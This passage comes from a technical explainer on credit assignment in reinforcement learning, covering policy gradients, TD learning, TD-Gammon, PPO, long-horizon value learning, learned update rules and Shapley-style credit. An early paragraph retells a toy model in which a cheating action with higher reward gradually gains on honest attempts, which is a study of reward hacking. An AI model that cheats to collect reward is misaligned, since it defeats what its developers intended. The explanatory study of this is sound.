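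Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and the only alternative has a reward of 0. If the good action is chosen with probability p, the average reward is p, so the good action's advantage is 1 − p and its score grows at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times slower. A given change in score also has less effect on a small probability, so the good action's probability grows about 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. Getting from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time needed to get from 1% to 50%.

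*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that the factor 1 − p makes the update larger when the agent tries a rare action. Learning is slow because the agent seldom tries it. The natural policy gradient compensates for this, so the score changes in proportion to the advantage alone. In the same example, the probability then grows 25 times more slowly at 1%, instead of 640 times, but the method also produces the large jumps that trapped some of Chung and colleagues' runs.

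The formula also implies that an action's early lead in probability tends to grow. Geodesic shows that if two actions have the same reward and a third has a lower one, the ratio of the first two actions' probabilities keeps moving in favor of whichever started out more likely. If those two start out equally likely and the agent learns from samples, chance determines which one comes to dominate.

A worse action can overtake a better one for a while. In one of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average and a cheat earns 1. Suppose the agent makes an honest attempt 10% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.09, so the score for honest attempts grows at 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 and the score for cheating at 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009. Once the agent makes honest attempts 99% of the time and cheats the other 1%, the average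 reward is 0.802. An honest attempt now earns slightly less than average, so cheating starts to catch up. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and don't prove that large language models behave the same way.

### Untried actions and exploration

An action that the agent never tries gets no credit, however good it is. In the formula, p = 0 makes the average change zero. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but an action with a one-in-a-billion chance is unlikely to come up in a million episodes. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on exploration, or trying actions that don't currently look best. Chung and colleagues proved for simple tasks that natural policy gradient finds the best action if the agent keeps sampling every action often enough. A common way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which Williams reported helped on some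 tasks.

Exploration is a practical problem in training language models. Developers often sample a group of answers to each question and compare their scores, but the group may contain no correct answer. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of G as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that any one answer is correct. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, a group of eight contains a correct answer only 7.7% of the time. If all eight are wrong, a method such as GRPO, which uses the group's average score as the baseline, gives every answer zero credit. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) argues that developers should treat such a group as a failure of exploration that they can fix, for example by having the model try a different strategy it already knows.

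The problem is more serious when the starting model is less likely to give a correct answer. According to a theorem in *SAGE* (2026), standard methods can't make a correct answer common unless the starting model already gave it with non-negligible probability. But failing eight times doesn't mean that the probability is negligible. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight answers were all wrong, and the model eventually solved about 65% of them during training. Repeated tries probably explain some of this. A network also uses the same weights for many problems, so credit earned on one can raise the chance of success on another.

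Designers can also give partial credit. In one example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the correct answer to a problem, 117, scores 1, while 118, the result of a known oversight, scores 0.6. A model that almost never reaches 117 can still learn from answering 118.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the rule. They trained a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight sampled answers to each. One version learned only from correct answers, making them more likely. Another learned only from incorrect answers, making them less likely. The team then measured the percentage of test problems that each version solved in one try, and the percentage it solved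 at least once in 256 tries:

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

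The model that never got credit for a correct answer did almost as well on MATH in one try as the models that learned from both. It also kept its ability to find a solution in many tries, which the model trained only on successes partly lost. (AIME has just 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.)

Because of the softmax, punishing mistakes can teach a model the right answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 60%, the right one 30% and a third one 10%. If it picks the wrong token and gets a reward of −1, the scores change in proportion to −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. A very large step, with α = 1, would change the probabilities to about 44%, 44% and 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to the token that the model already ranked second, so this works well only if the model already gives the right answer a relatively high probability. Rewarding a correct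 answer, by contrast, takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct ones.

The two versions are also more similar than they look. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 reinforces only successes and a baseline of 1 penalizes only failures. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, so in theory both versions should move the weights in the same direction on average. The differences must come from limited sampling and details of the training method. They match what Chung and colleagues found in much smaller tasks, where a low baseline made the agent commit early and a high one kept its behavior varied.

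Later experiments found limits to learning from failures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with two models, on mathematics and on a set of logic puzzles called SynLogic that the models could hardly solve at first:

| Model and test | Before training | Both | Correct only | Incorrect only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
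| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

The models learned nothing about the puzzles from failures alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly draws out abilities that a model already has. Noise is probably also part of the reason. If 98.5% of answers are wrong, a baseline of 1 penalizes nearly every answer and gives no credit to the few correct ones, which hold most of the information. The calculation used for the pointless turns gives a variance about 66 times as high as with a baseline of 0.

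Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also dispute how general the original result is. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that training on failures alone matched the standard method only when the model had 32 tries. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, training on either successes or failures alone made performance worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes alone led the model to guess answers without working them out, while training on failures alone kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produced garbled text.

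Zhu and colleagues reported that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, and that including successes at one-tenth weight prevented this. Tang and colleagues got their best results with successes at half the weight of failures. The right ratio probably depends on the model and the task, but the case for using both is strong. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on both successes and failures beat training on either alone, on both tests and with both models.

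## How credit reaches earlier actions through predicted value

REINFORCE can't credit any action until the episode ends, but an agent that predicts its return along the way can assign credit sooner. If its predicted return in the key-and-door task rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when it picks up the key, that rise shows what the key was worth, however the episode ends. The agent has to learn the predictions too, and it can do so through **temporal-difference (TD) learning**, which corrects each prediction toward the next.

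### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that scored a board by adding up features, such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead, scored the boards it could reach, and worked backward, assuming each side would pick its best move. Every position therefore had a direct score and a look-ahead score. The look-ahead score was more reliable because the quality of the scoring formula mattered less the further ahead the program searched.

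On each turn, the program compared the direct score it had saved on its previous turn with the look-ahead score of the current position. Samuel called the difference "delta". If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favor deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. The program tracked how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from those correlations. It used 16 features at a time, held 22 in reserve, and regularly swapped out the ones that correlated least with delta.

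A program that learns from its own predictions can end up with predictions that are consistent with one another but unrelated to winning. For example, a formula that scores every board as zero always has a delta of zero. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on the difference in pieces, so that this term worked much like a reward. He noted that reversing the weight's sign would make the program learn to play better and better give-away checkers.

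Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to play checkers better than the person who programmed it. He wrote in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program had improved greatly but still couldn't outplay masters.

### The temporal-difference rule

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned the idea into a general method and proved that it converges in special cases. Earlier methods assigned credit by the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. Sutton's rule uses the difference between one prediction and the next:

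V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received between them, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. The part in brackets is the TD error, which is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted one step earlier. At the end of an episode there is no next situation, so V(s′) is 0.

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task succeeds three times in a row, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all values starting at 0:

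| | Value at the start | Value after taking the key | Value at the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first run, only the last step has a TD error, because every earlier prediction of 0 is followed by another prediction of 0. This error moves the value at the door halfway from 0 to 1. On the second run, the door's value is already 0.5 when the agent reaches it, so the value after taking the key moves halfway from 0 to 0.5. The value at the start doesn't change until the third run, because credit moves back only one step per run.

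An agent that waited for the result and moved every value halfway toward it would have all three at 0.5 after one run. TD learning is slower here, but it assigns credit more precisely once its predictions are accurate. If the agent makes each choice by coin flip and learns from many runs, including failures, the three values settle around 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 (with a small enough step size). The TD errors on a successful run are then 1/4 for taking the key, 0 for the turn and 1/2 for opening the door, which are the advantages calculated at the beginning. The turn now gets zero credit on every run, whereas with REINFORCE its credit averaged out to roughly zero only after hundreds of runs. In a game with dice, a single TD error also includes luck, but its average is still the advantage.

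### Eligibility traces and discounting

An **eligibility trace** lets credit travel back more than one step at a time. Each situation gets a trace of 1 when the agent visits it, and the trace is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes the values of all the situations visited so far, in proportion to their traces.

With λ = 0.5, the first successful run sets the three values to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Without traces, the start took three runs to reach 0.125. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain TD rule, while λ = 1 raises all three values to 0.5 in that first run, as if the agent had waited for the result before updating them.

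Discounting has a different purpose, and Samuel's program needed something like it to finish games. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so every move seemed to lead to a winning position and the scores didn't favor the direct route. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was carried back, so the program chose quick wins and slow losses. He wrote that several early attempts at learning failed for lack of this "direction sense".

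The drawback of discounting is that distant rewards almost disappear. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004%. An agent with this discount would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 20,000 a thousand steps later. Raising γ to 0.999 preserves 37% of the value at 1,000 steps, but the predictions then have to cover a much longer period.

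### TD-Gammon

The best-known early success of TD learning was a backgammon program. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, trained a neural network to predict the chances of four outcomes: an ordinary win or a double-value win for either side. The network played both sides of every game, always choosing the move with the best predicted outcome. After each move, the training program changed the weights by this rule, which has no discounting:

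change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Y is the network's prediction, and at the end of the game the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. The rule handles both kinds of credit assignment. The powers of λ determine how much of the change goes to earlier predictions, and the gradients, computed by backpropagation, show which weights produced those predictions.

The weights started out random, so the network played very badly at first, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the normal 50 or 60. It learned basic tactics within a few thousand games and more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands. With only the raw board as input, a network with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used features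 he designed by hand.

Tesauro then gave the TD networks the same handmade features, and they far surpassed Neurogammon. Successive versions played some of the best players in the world:

| Version | Games | Net result in points | Points per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Most commercial programs of the time lost more than a point per game against such players. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who won the last of these matches by a single point, thought TD-Gammon had found some new strategies that were better than the ones top players usually used.

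Forty games with dice are too few to prove that the program equalled a champion, although Robertie also judged its play to be very close to the best. TD learning doesn't account for all of its strength, because version 2.0 added a short look-ahead search and used a 1970s formula for decisions about doubling the stakes. The experiments with the raw board are cleaner evidence, showing that a network can learn a good deal of backgammon from only wins, losses and its own changing predictions.

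### Real results are noisy and predictions are biased

An agent can also combine real rewards with a prediction. An **n-step return** adds up the next n rewards and then uses the predicted value for everything after that:

n-step return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the target in the TD rule, and with n as long as the episode it is the full return. A larger n adds noise, because each extra action and chance event affects the sum, while a smaller n relies more on the prediction, which may be wrong. If the agent hasn't yet learned that holding a key has any value, one-step learning gives it no credit for taking the key, even on a successful run.

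Choosing how many steps to use is harder when an agent learns from old data. **Q-learning** predicts the return of each action, Q(s, a), assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterward. Its one-step target is r + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation). DQN, a widely used version, computes Q with a neural network. Suppose an old recording shows the agent taking the key, turning left and leaving the door closed. The three-step return is 0, so taking the key seems worthless. A one-step target avoids this error because it uses the highest Q in the next situation, regardless of what the agent did there.

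*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes this weakness of n-step returns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that with recorded data, it is unclear which policy the learned values describe.

But taking the highest Q also creates a bias. If three actions are all worth 0 and the network estimates them at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.1. This overestimate then carries back to the estimate for the previous situation.

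### Joining predictions to action probabilities

TD-Gammon had no separate policy, since it simply picked the move with the best prediction. This requires checking every move, which is impractical for a robot arm whose motors can take any of a continuous range of settings. **Actor-critic** methods train two things together. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts values. After each action, the critic corrects its prediction by the TD rule, and the actor uses the REINFORCE update with the TD error in place of the return:

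change in the actor's weights = α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] × ∇log π(a)

V(s) is a baseline that depends on the state, and r + γV(s′) replaces the noisy return with a prediction. This makes the actor's credit less noisy, but errors in the critic's predictions carry over into it.

**Generalized advantage estimation** (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the designer choose how far to trust the critic. It adds up the current TD error, δₜ, and all the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

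estimated advantage = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

On a successful run of the key-and-door task, with γ = 1, the estimates depend on λ and on how good the critic is:

| Critic | λ | Take the key | Turn left | Open the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Accurate | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Untrained (predicts 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
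| Untrained (predicts 0) | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Untrained (predicts 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the critic is accurate, λ = 0 gives each action the correct credit, and a higher λ only adds noise, which averages out over many runs. If the critic is untrained, λ = 0 gives the key no credit, and λ = 1 gives the same credit as REINFORCE without a baseline. Designers often set λ to about 0.95 so that the agent can learn from real results before the critic is accurate.

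**Proximal policy optimization** (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, adds a limit on how far the policy moves. Collecting episodes is expensive, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. The advantages describe the policy that played those episodes, and they become less accurate as the policy changes. For each action, PPO calculates the ratio of its new probability to its old one, ρ, and maximizes the smaller of two quantities:

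ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

A is the estimated advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, if an action has a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, its term in the objective stops raising the probability once it reaches 60%. If the advantage is negative, the term stops lowering the probability once it reaches 40%. A good action that starts at 1% stops at 1.2% in the first batch, so it would need at least 22 batches to reach 50%. The limit isn't strict, because updates for other situations change the same weights. GRPO, the method for language models mentioned earlier, keeps this clipping but has no critic.

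Actor-critic methods also depend on details that seem minor, such as the signal that marks the end of each episode. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained A2C, an actor-critic method, on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. It scored 0.996, where 1 is perfect. When Luo hid that signal, the score fell to 0.0007, even though the game still reset as before. An artificial signal every 29 steps restored the score to 0.992. Without any signal, the method treats the next game as a continuation of the last, so its predictions for one game affect those for another.

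### How errors build up over long tasks

The plain TD rule moves credit back one step per update, so credit takes about T successive updates to reach a state T steps before the goal. *GTRL* (2026) explains that each update carries forward the error of the one before it. If every update added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, a prediction 512 steps from the goal would be off by about 51. With 64-step returns, credit would cover that distance in 8 updates, and the prediction would be off by 0.8.

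Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their task, called combination-lock, is a row of situations, each with one right and one wrong action. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning, so it has to learn the whole combination. They trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 situations.

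As the locks got longer, one-step DQN got worse faster than the other version. Both versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's predictions were much further from the true values, and these prediction errors grew with distance from the goal. Each prediction agreed well with the next, so the TD error alone would not have revealed the problem. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out some setting that would work.

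They also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. In the other three, a robot arm had to solve a button puzzle (two tasks) or move eight cubes (one task). The agents learned only from these recordings. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. A network with 591 million weights, up to 35 times the size of the original ones, did better on some tasks but still couldn't master them.

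Shortening the chain of predictions with n-step returns helped much more, and the same method then did substantially better on many of the tasks. Park and colleagues also built SHARSA, which first chooses a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method they tried reached 100% on every task.

N-step returns shorten the chain only by a fixed factor. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) shortens it further by using a property of goal-reaching tasks. If a goal is d steps away, its value is γᵈ, so the value of a route through a halfway point is the product of the values of its two halves. By joining segments of equal length, a program can cover 1,024 steps in 10 rounds instead of 1,024.

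Transitive RL picks the segments at random, so it may build the value of a long route from short ones that it hasn't learned yet. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, fixed the order. Their method, DCRL, splits each recorded route in half repeatedly, learns the single steps first and works up to the whole route. It also uses n-step returns to join pieces of different recordings into shorter routes. They compared the percentage of attempts in which each method reached the goal:

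| Task | One-step TD | Real returns only | n-step TD | SHARSA | Transitive RL | DCRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 78 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| 4×5 button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| 4×6 button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 53 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 1 | 21 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 33 | 49 | 55 | 45 | 64 |

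When Jeon and Lee trained long routes before short ones, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. But long chains of predictions can't be the whole problem, because SHARSA did best on both cube tasks, which take fewer steps than the maze. Choosing subgoals must help in some other way too. DCRL also assumes that an action always has the same result, because multiplying the values of two halves of a route generally gives the wrong value when chance is involved.

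Abraham and colleagues kept the one-step target and used longer stretches of recorded experience only as a check. The best possible return from a situation can't be lower, on average, than what the agent gets by following the recorded actions for some steps and then acting optimally. If a prediction falls below that amount, their method raises it. If a later prediction is so high that it implies the best action at an earlier point is worth more than the network predicts, the method lowers the later prediction. This outperformed both one-step and n-step learning on a range of simulated robot tasks with a similar amount of computation. In their version of the giant maze, where the agent learned from new attempts as well as recordings, n-step returns did worse as n grew, although they helped a lot in the table above. The best n therefore seems to depend heavily on the data and the training setup.

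### A learning rule discovered by machine

People worked out all of these rules by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that found one by itself, including its own alternative to value functions and its own way of learning one prediction from another. The program trained only on toy problems, but the rule also worked to some extent on Atari games.

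A much larger version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each agent has a policy and produces extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and sets the targets for the agent's next update. The meta-network starts out random, so the agents learn nothing useful at first. The program runs many agents in different games, measures how well they do after their updates, and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would have done better. It then freezes the meta-network, which becomes a learning rule for new agents.

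The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on games not used in the discovery. A second rule, Disco103, came from 103 environments. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat the best existing methods or performed competitively on several benchmarks, and that discovery worked better with more varied environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) summarizes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on three video-game benchmarks, Atari, Procgen and Crafter. During discovery, the extra predictions came to anticipate things like large upcoming rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be. According to Luo's analysis, Disco103 still uses the older idea of calculating a temporal-difference error for an ordinary value estimate.

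Tests in 2026 gave Disco103 a more mixed record. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, four of them Atari games that the agents read from the console's memory instead of the screen. These are the average scores of five agents:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
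| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six, although scores varied a lot between agents. The *Nature* results came from much larger networks that learned from images over far more steps, so this comparison doesn't contradict them. It suggests that Disco103's advantage may not carry over to small agents with little training.

Luo compared Disco103 with standard methods on small tasks designed to isolate particular difficulties. In DeepSea, the agent has to make a long series of correct moves to find the only large reward. Disco103, DQN and A2C solved it in most runs up to a depth of 12, while PPO did so only up to 8. At a depth of 14, A2C found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but was no longer reaching it at the end of training, so finding a reward doesn't help unless the agent can reliably credit the actions that led to it. In another test, Luo reversed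 the controls of Catch partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but this advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of old experience.

Discovering a rule also takes a lot of computation. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores. Gaspard tried a much smaller search, using 16 randomly generated games and about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. Agents trained with the resulting rule beat those trained with the random starting rule on all 26 test games, but beat DQN on only one.

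## Measuring what a single action contributed

With an accurate critic, the three choices in a successful key-and-door run get credits of 1/4, 0 and 1/2. These are advantages, but advantage is only one way to define what an action contributed. Two other common definitions give different numbers for the same run:

| Definition | Take the key | Turn left | Open the door | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
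| Advantage | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Counterfactual credit (the result minus the result without that action) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three give the turn nothing. They disagree about the key and the door because they compare the run with different alternatives.

### Three definitions of credit

**Advantage** compares an action with the policy's average action, and the credits add up to the return minus the expected return at the start. The key gets only 1/4 because the agent might still leave the door closed. Advantage is the right definition for training a policy because the average REINFORCE update depends on exactly this quantity. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that it also matches the usual definition of an action's causal effect on the return if the agent can see the full state. However, it averages over everything that could have happened next,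 so it doesn't show what the action did in a particular run.

**Counterfactual credit** is how much lower the result would be if a default replaced one action and the rest of the run stayed fixed. If the defaults are skipping the key and leaving the door closed, either replacement lowers the result from 1 to 0, so both actions get a credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the reward. If the agent had picked up two keys that both fit, removing either one would change nothing, so each pickup would get a credit of 0, even though the agent needed one of the keys. Counterfactual credit is useful for checking whether a single action was necessary, or for finding which one action to change in a failed run.

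The **Shapley value** is a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. We start with the default for every action, switch to the real actions one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the result. We then average each action's changes over all possible orders. Switching to "take the key" raises the result from 0 to 1 only if we have already switched to "open the door", which is true in half of the orders, so each action gets 1/2. If the agent took two keys and either one would work, opening the door would get 2/3 and taking each key 1/6. The credits add up to the real result minus the all-default result, which makes the Shapley value the natural choice for sharing out a fixed total. But an exact calculation has to consider every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows from 8 for three actions to about 10³⁰ for 100.

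The Shapley value and the advantage are more closely related than they appear in the table. If the default for each choice is a coin flip, the Shapley values are 3/8, 0 and 3/8, which add up to 3/4, as the advantages do. Replacing the coin flips with the actual choices in chronological order gives the advantages, since the key raises the expected result from 1/4 to 1/2 and the door raises it from 1/2 to 1. In the opposite order, the door adds 1/4 and the key adds 1/2. Each choice's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders.

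### Shapley credit and the choice of default

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) show in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* how much the default matters. Their agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which takes 13 steps. When the default was a random action, the steps got nearly equal credit because each one has to be right, though the credit tapered off after the door because even a random agent often reaches a nearby goal by chance. They then used a default that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. The steps after the door got almost no credit, because the default would have taken them anyway. The credit went in equal shares to picking up the key, unlocking the door, and the steps in the first room that the default would have got wrong.

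Li and colleagues also used Shapley values for training. Their program replays a run with some actions replaced. It reuses the recorded events until the replay diverges from the original, then simulates new ones. Much of the luck in the original run therefore cancels out when the two are compared.

They compared their method with REINFORCE, PPO and eight earlier credit assignment methods on two small tasks. In the first, which takes about 100 steps, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where the reward is random. Several of the older methods did as well as the new one or better on this task, but the new method beat them all when random noise was added to every reward. The second task was a lock that needs up to 25 correct actions in a row and offers a smaller reward for giving up at any point. All the methods started with a recording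 of one success, but every method except the new one collapsed by a length of 15. The new method needed fewer episodes on the lock but not less simulation overall, because it simulated 16 altered runs for each real one.

Li and colleagues also present a proof that giving each action its own Shapley value leaves the average policy update unchanged. The key-and-door task appears to be a counterexample. When default actions are chosen by coin flip, opening the door with the key has a Shapley value of 3/8 and leaving it closed has a value of −3/8. These values differ by 3/4, while the two actions' expected returns differ by 1. The update therefore still favors opening the door, but less strongly than it should.

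### RUDDER pays for changes in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, dealt with delayed rewards by moving the reward to the steps that earned it, an approach called return decomposition. RUDDER works in three steps:

1. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it, learns from completed episodes to predict the final return at every step.
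2. The training program pays each step the change in that prediction.
3. If the predictions miss part of the real return, the program adds the difference at the end.

The total reward for each episode stays the same, so the best policy does too. On a successful key-and-door run, accurate predictions of the return are 1/2 after the key, 1/2 after the turn and 1 after the door. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, so the rewards are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. They add up to the full return because the first reward is measured from zero, whereas the advantage of the key is measured from the expected return beforehand, which was 1/4.

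These rewards resemble TD errors, but the LSTM learns directly from final returns, so credit doesn't have to move back through a long chain of predictions. Errors in neighboring predictions also tend to be similar, so they mostly cancel when the program subtracts one prediction from the other.

RUDDER was first tested on three artificial tasks, with 100 trials each. In one of them, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 points immediately. On all three tasks, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than TD learning with eligibility traces to reach 90% of the best possible return. Its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the reward's delay.

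They then added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games. It made a large difference on four games that they picked out for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO with RUDDER | PPO alone | Delay in frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 |

Over all 52 games, RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and PPO alone on 23, a split that could easily be chance. Each game had only three training runs. The results support RUDDER for long delays but not as a general improvement. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledged that training the LSTM takes extra time, that it has difficulty with extremely long sequences, and that its mistakes can create false rewards. For Atari, they had to cut episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

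### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, measured how much likelier an action looks once the outcome is known. If π is the policy's probability for the action and h is its probability given the return that followed, then:

credit = (1 − π/h) × return

The coin-flip agent takes the key half the time overall but every time in successful runs, so π = 1/2, h = 1, and the key gets a credit of 1/2. Half of the successful runs include a left turn, so h equals π and the turn gets 0. The door gets 1/2. In a failed run, the return is zero, so all the credits are zero. Half of the runs in which the agent takes the key succeed, so the key's average credit is 1/4, which is its advantage.

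A network can learn h by supervised learning, since the task is to predict the agent's action from the situation and the outcome. But the formula is exact only if every action could have led to every return. Skipping the key can never lead to a return of 1, so the formula gives skipping a credit of 0, although its advantage is −1/4.

A second version uses h, the probability that the agent took the action given a situation it reached later. It multiplies each later reward by h/π, where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action, and it can do this even for actions the agent didn't take. If the agent gets to the door with the key, the ratio is 2 for taking the key and 0 for skipping it, so one successful run provides information about both actions. Averaged over all runs, this gives the correct expected returns of 1/2 and 0.

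Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions only on small diagnostic tasks, where they generally learned faster than standard methods. But when there were noisy rewards between the action and its effect, the version based on returns did no better than the standard method, because it had to learn the noise as well. The version based on later situations failed when the agent couldn't tell those situations apart. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* left larger networks and tasks to future research, and two years later *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still called the algorithm "largely theoretical". The idea has since returned in work on language models, such as *TreeHCA* (2026), where the model scores its own recorded actions after seeing a successful outcome.

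Hindsight can also remove the effect of luck from an action's credit. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses information from later in the episode to build a better baseline. Suppose a coin toss at the end of the key-and-door task adds 10 points to the return half the time. A baseline that accounts for the toss can subtract those points, so they don't obscure the effect of picking up the key. But the baseline can't use information that depends on the action. If it accounted for whether the agent had a key at the door, it would also subtract the credit for picking up the key.

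### Credit within a team

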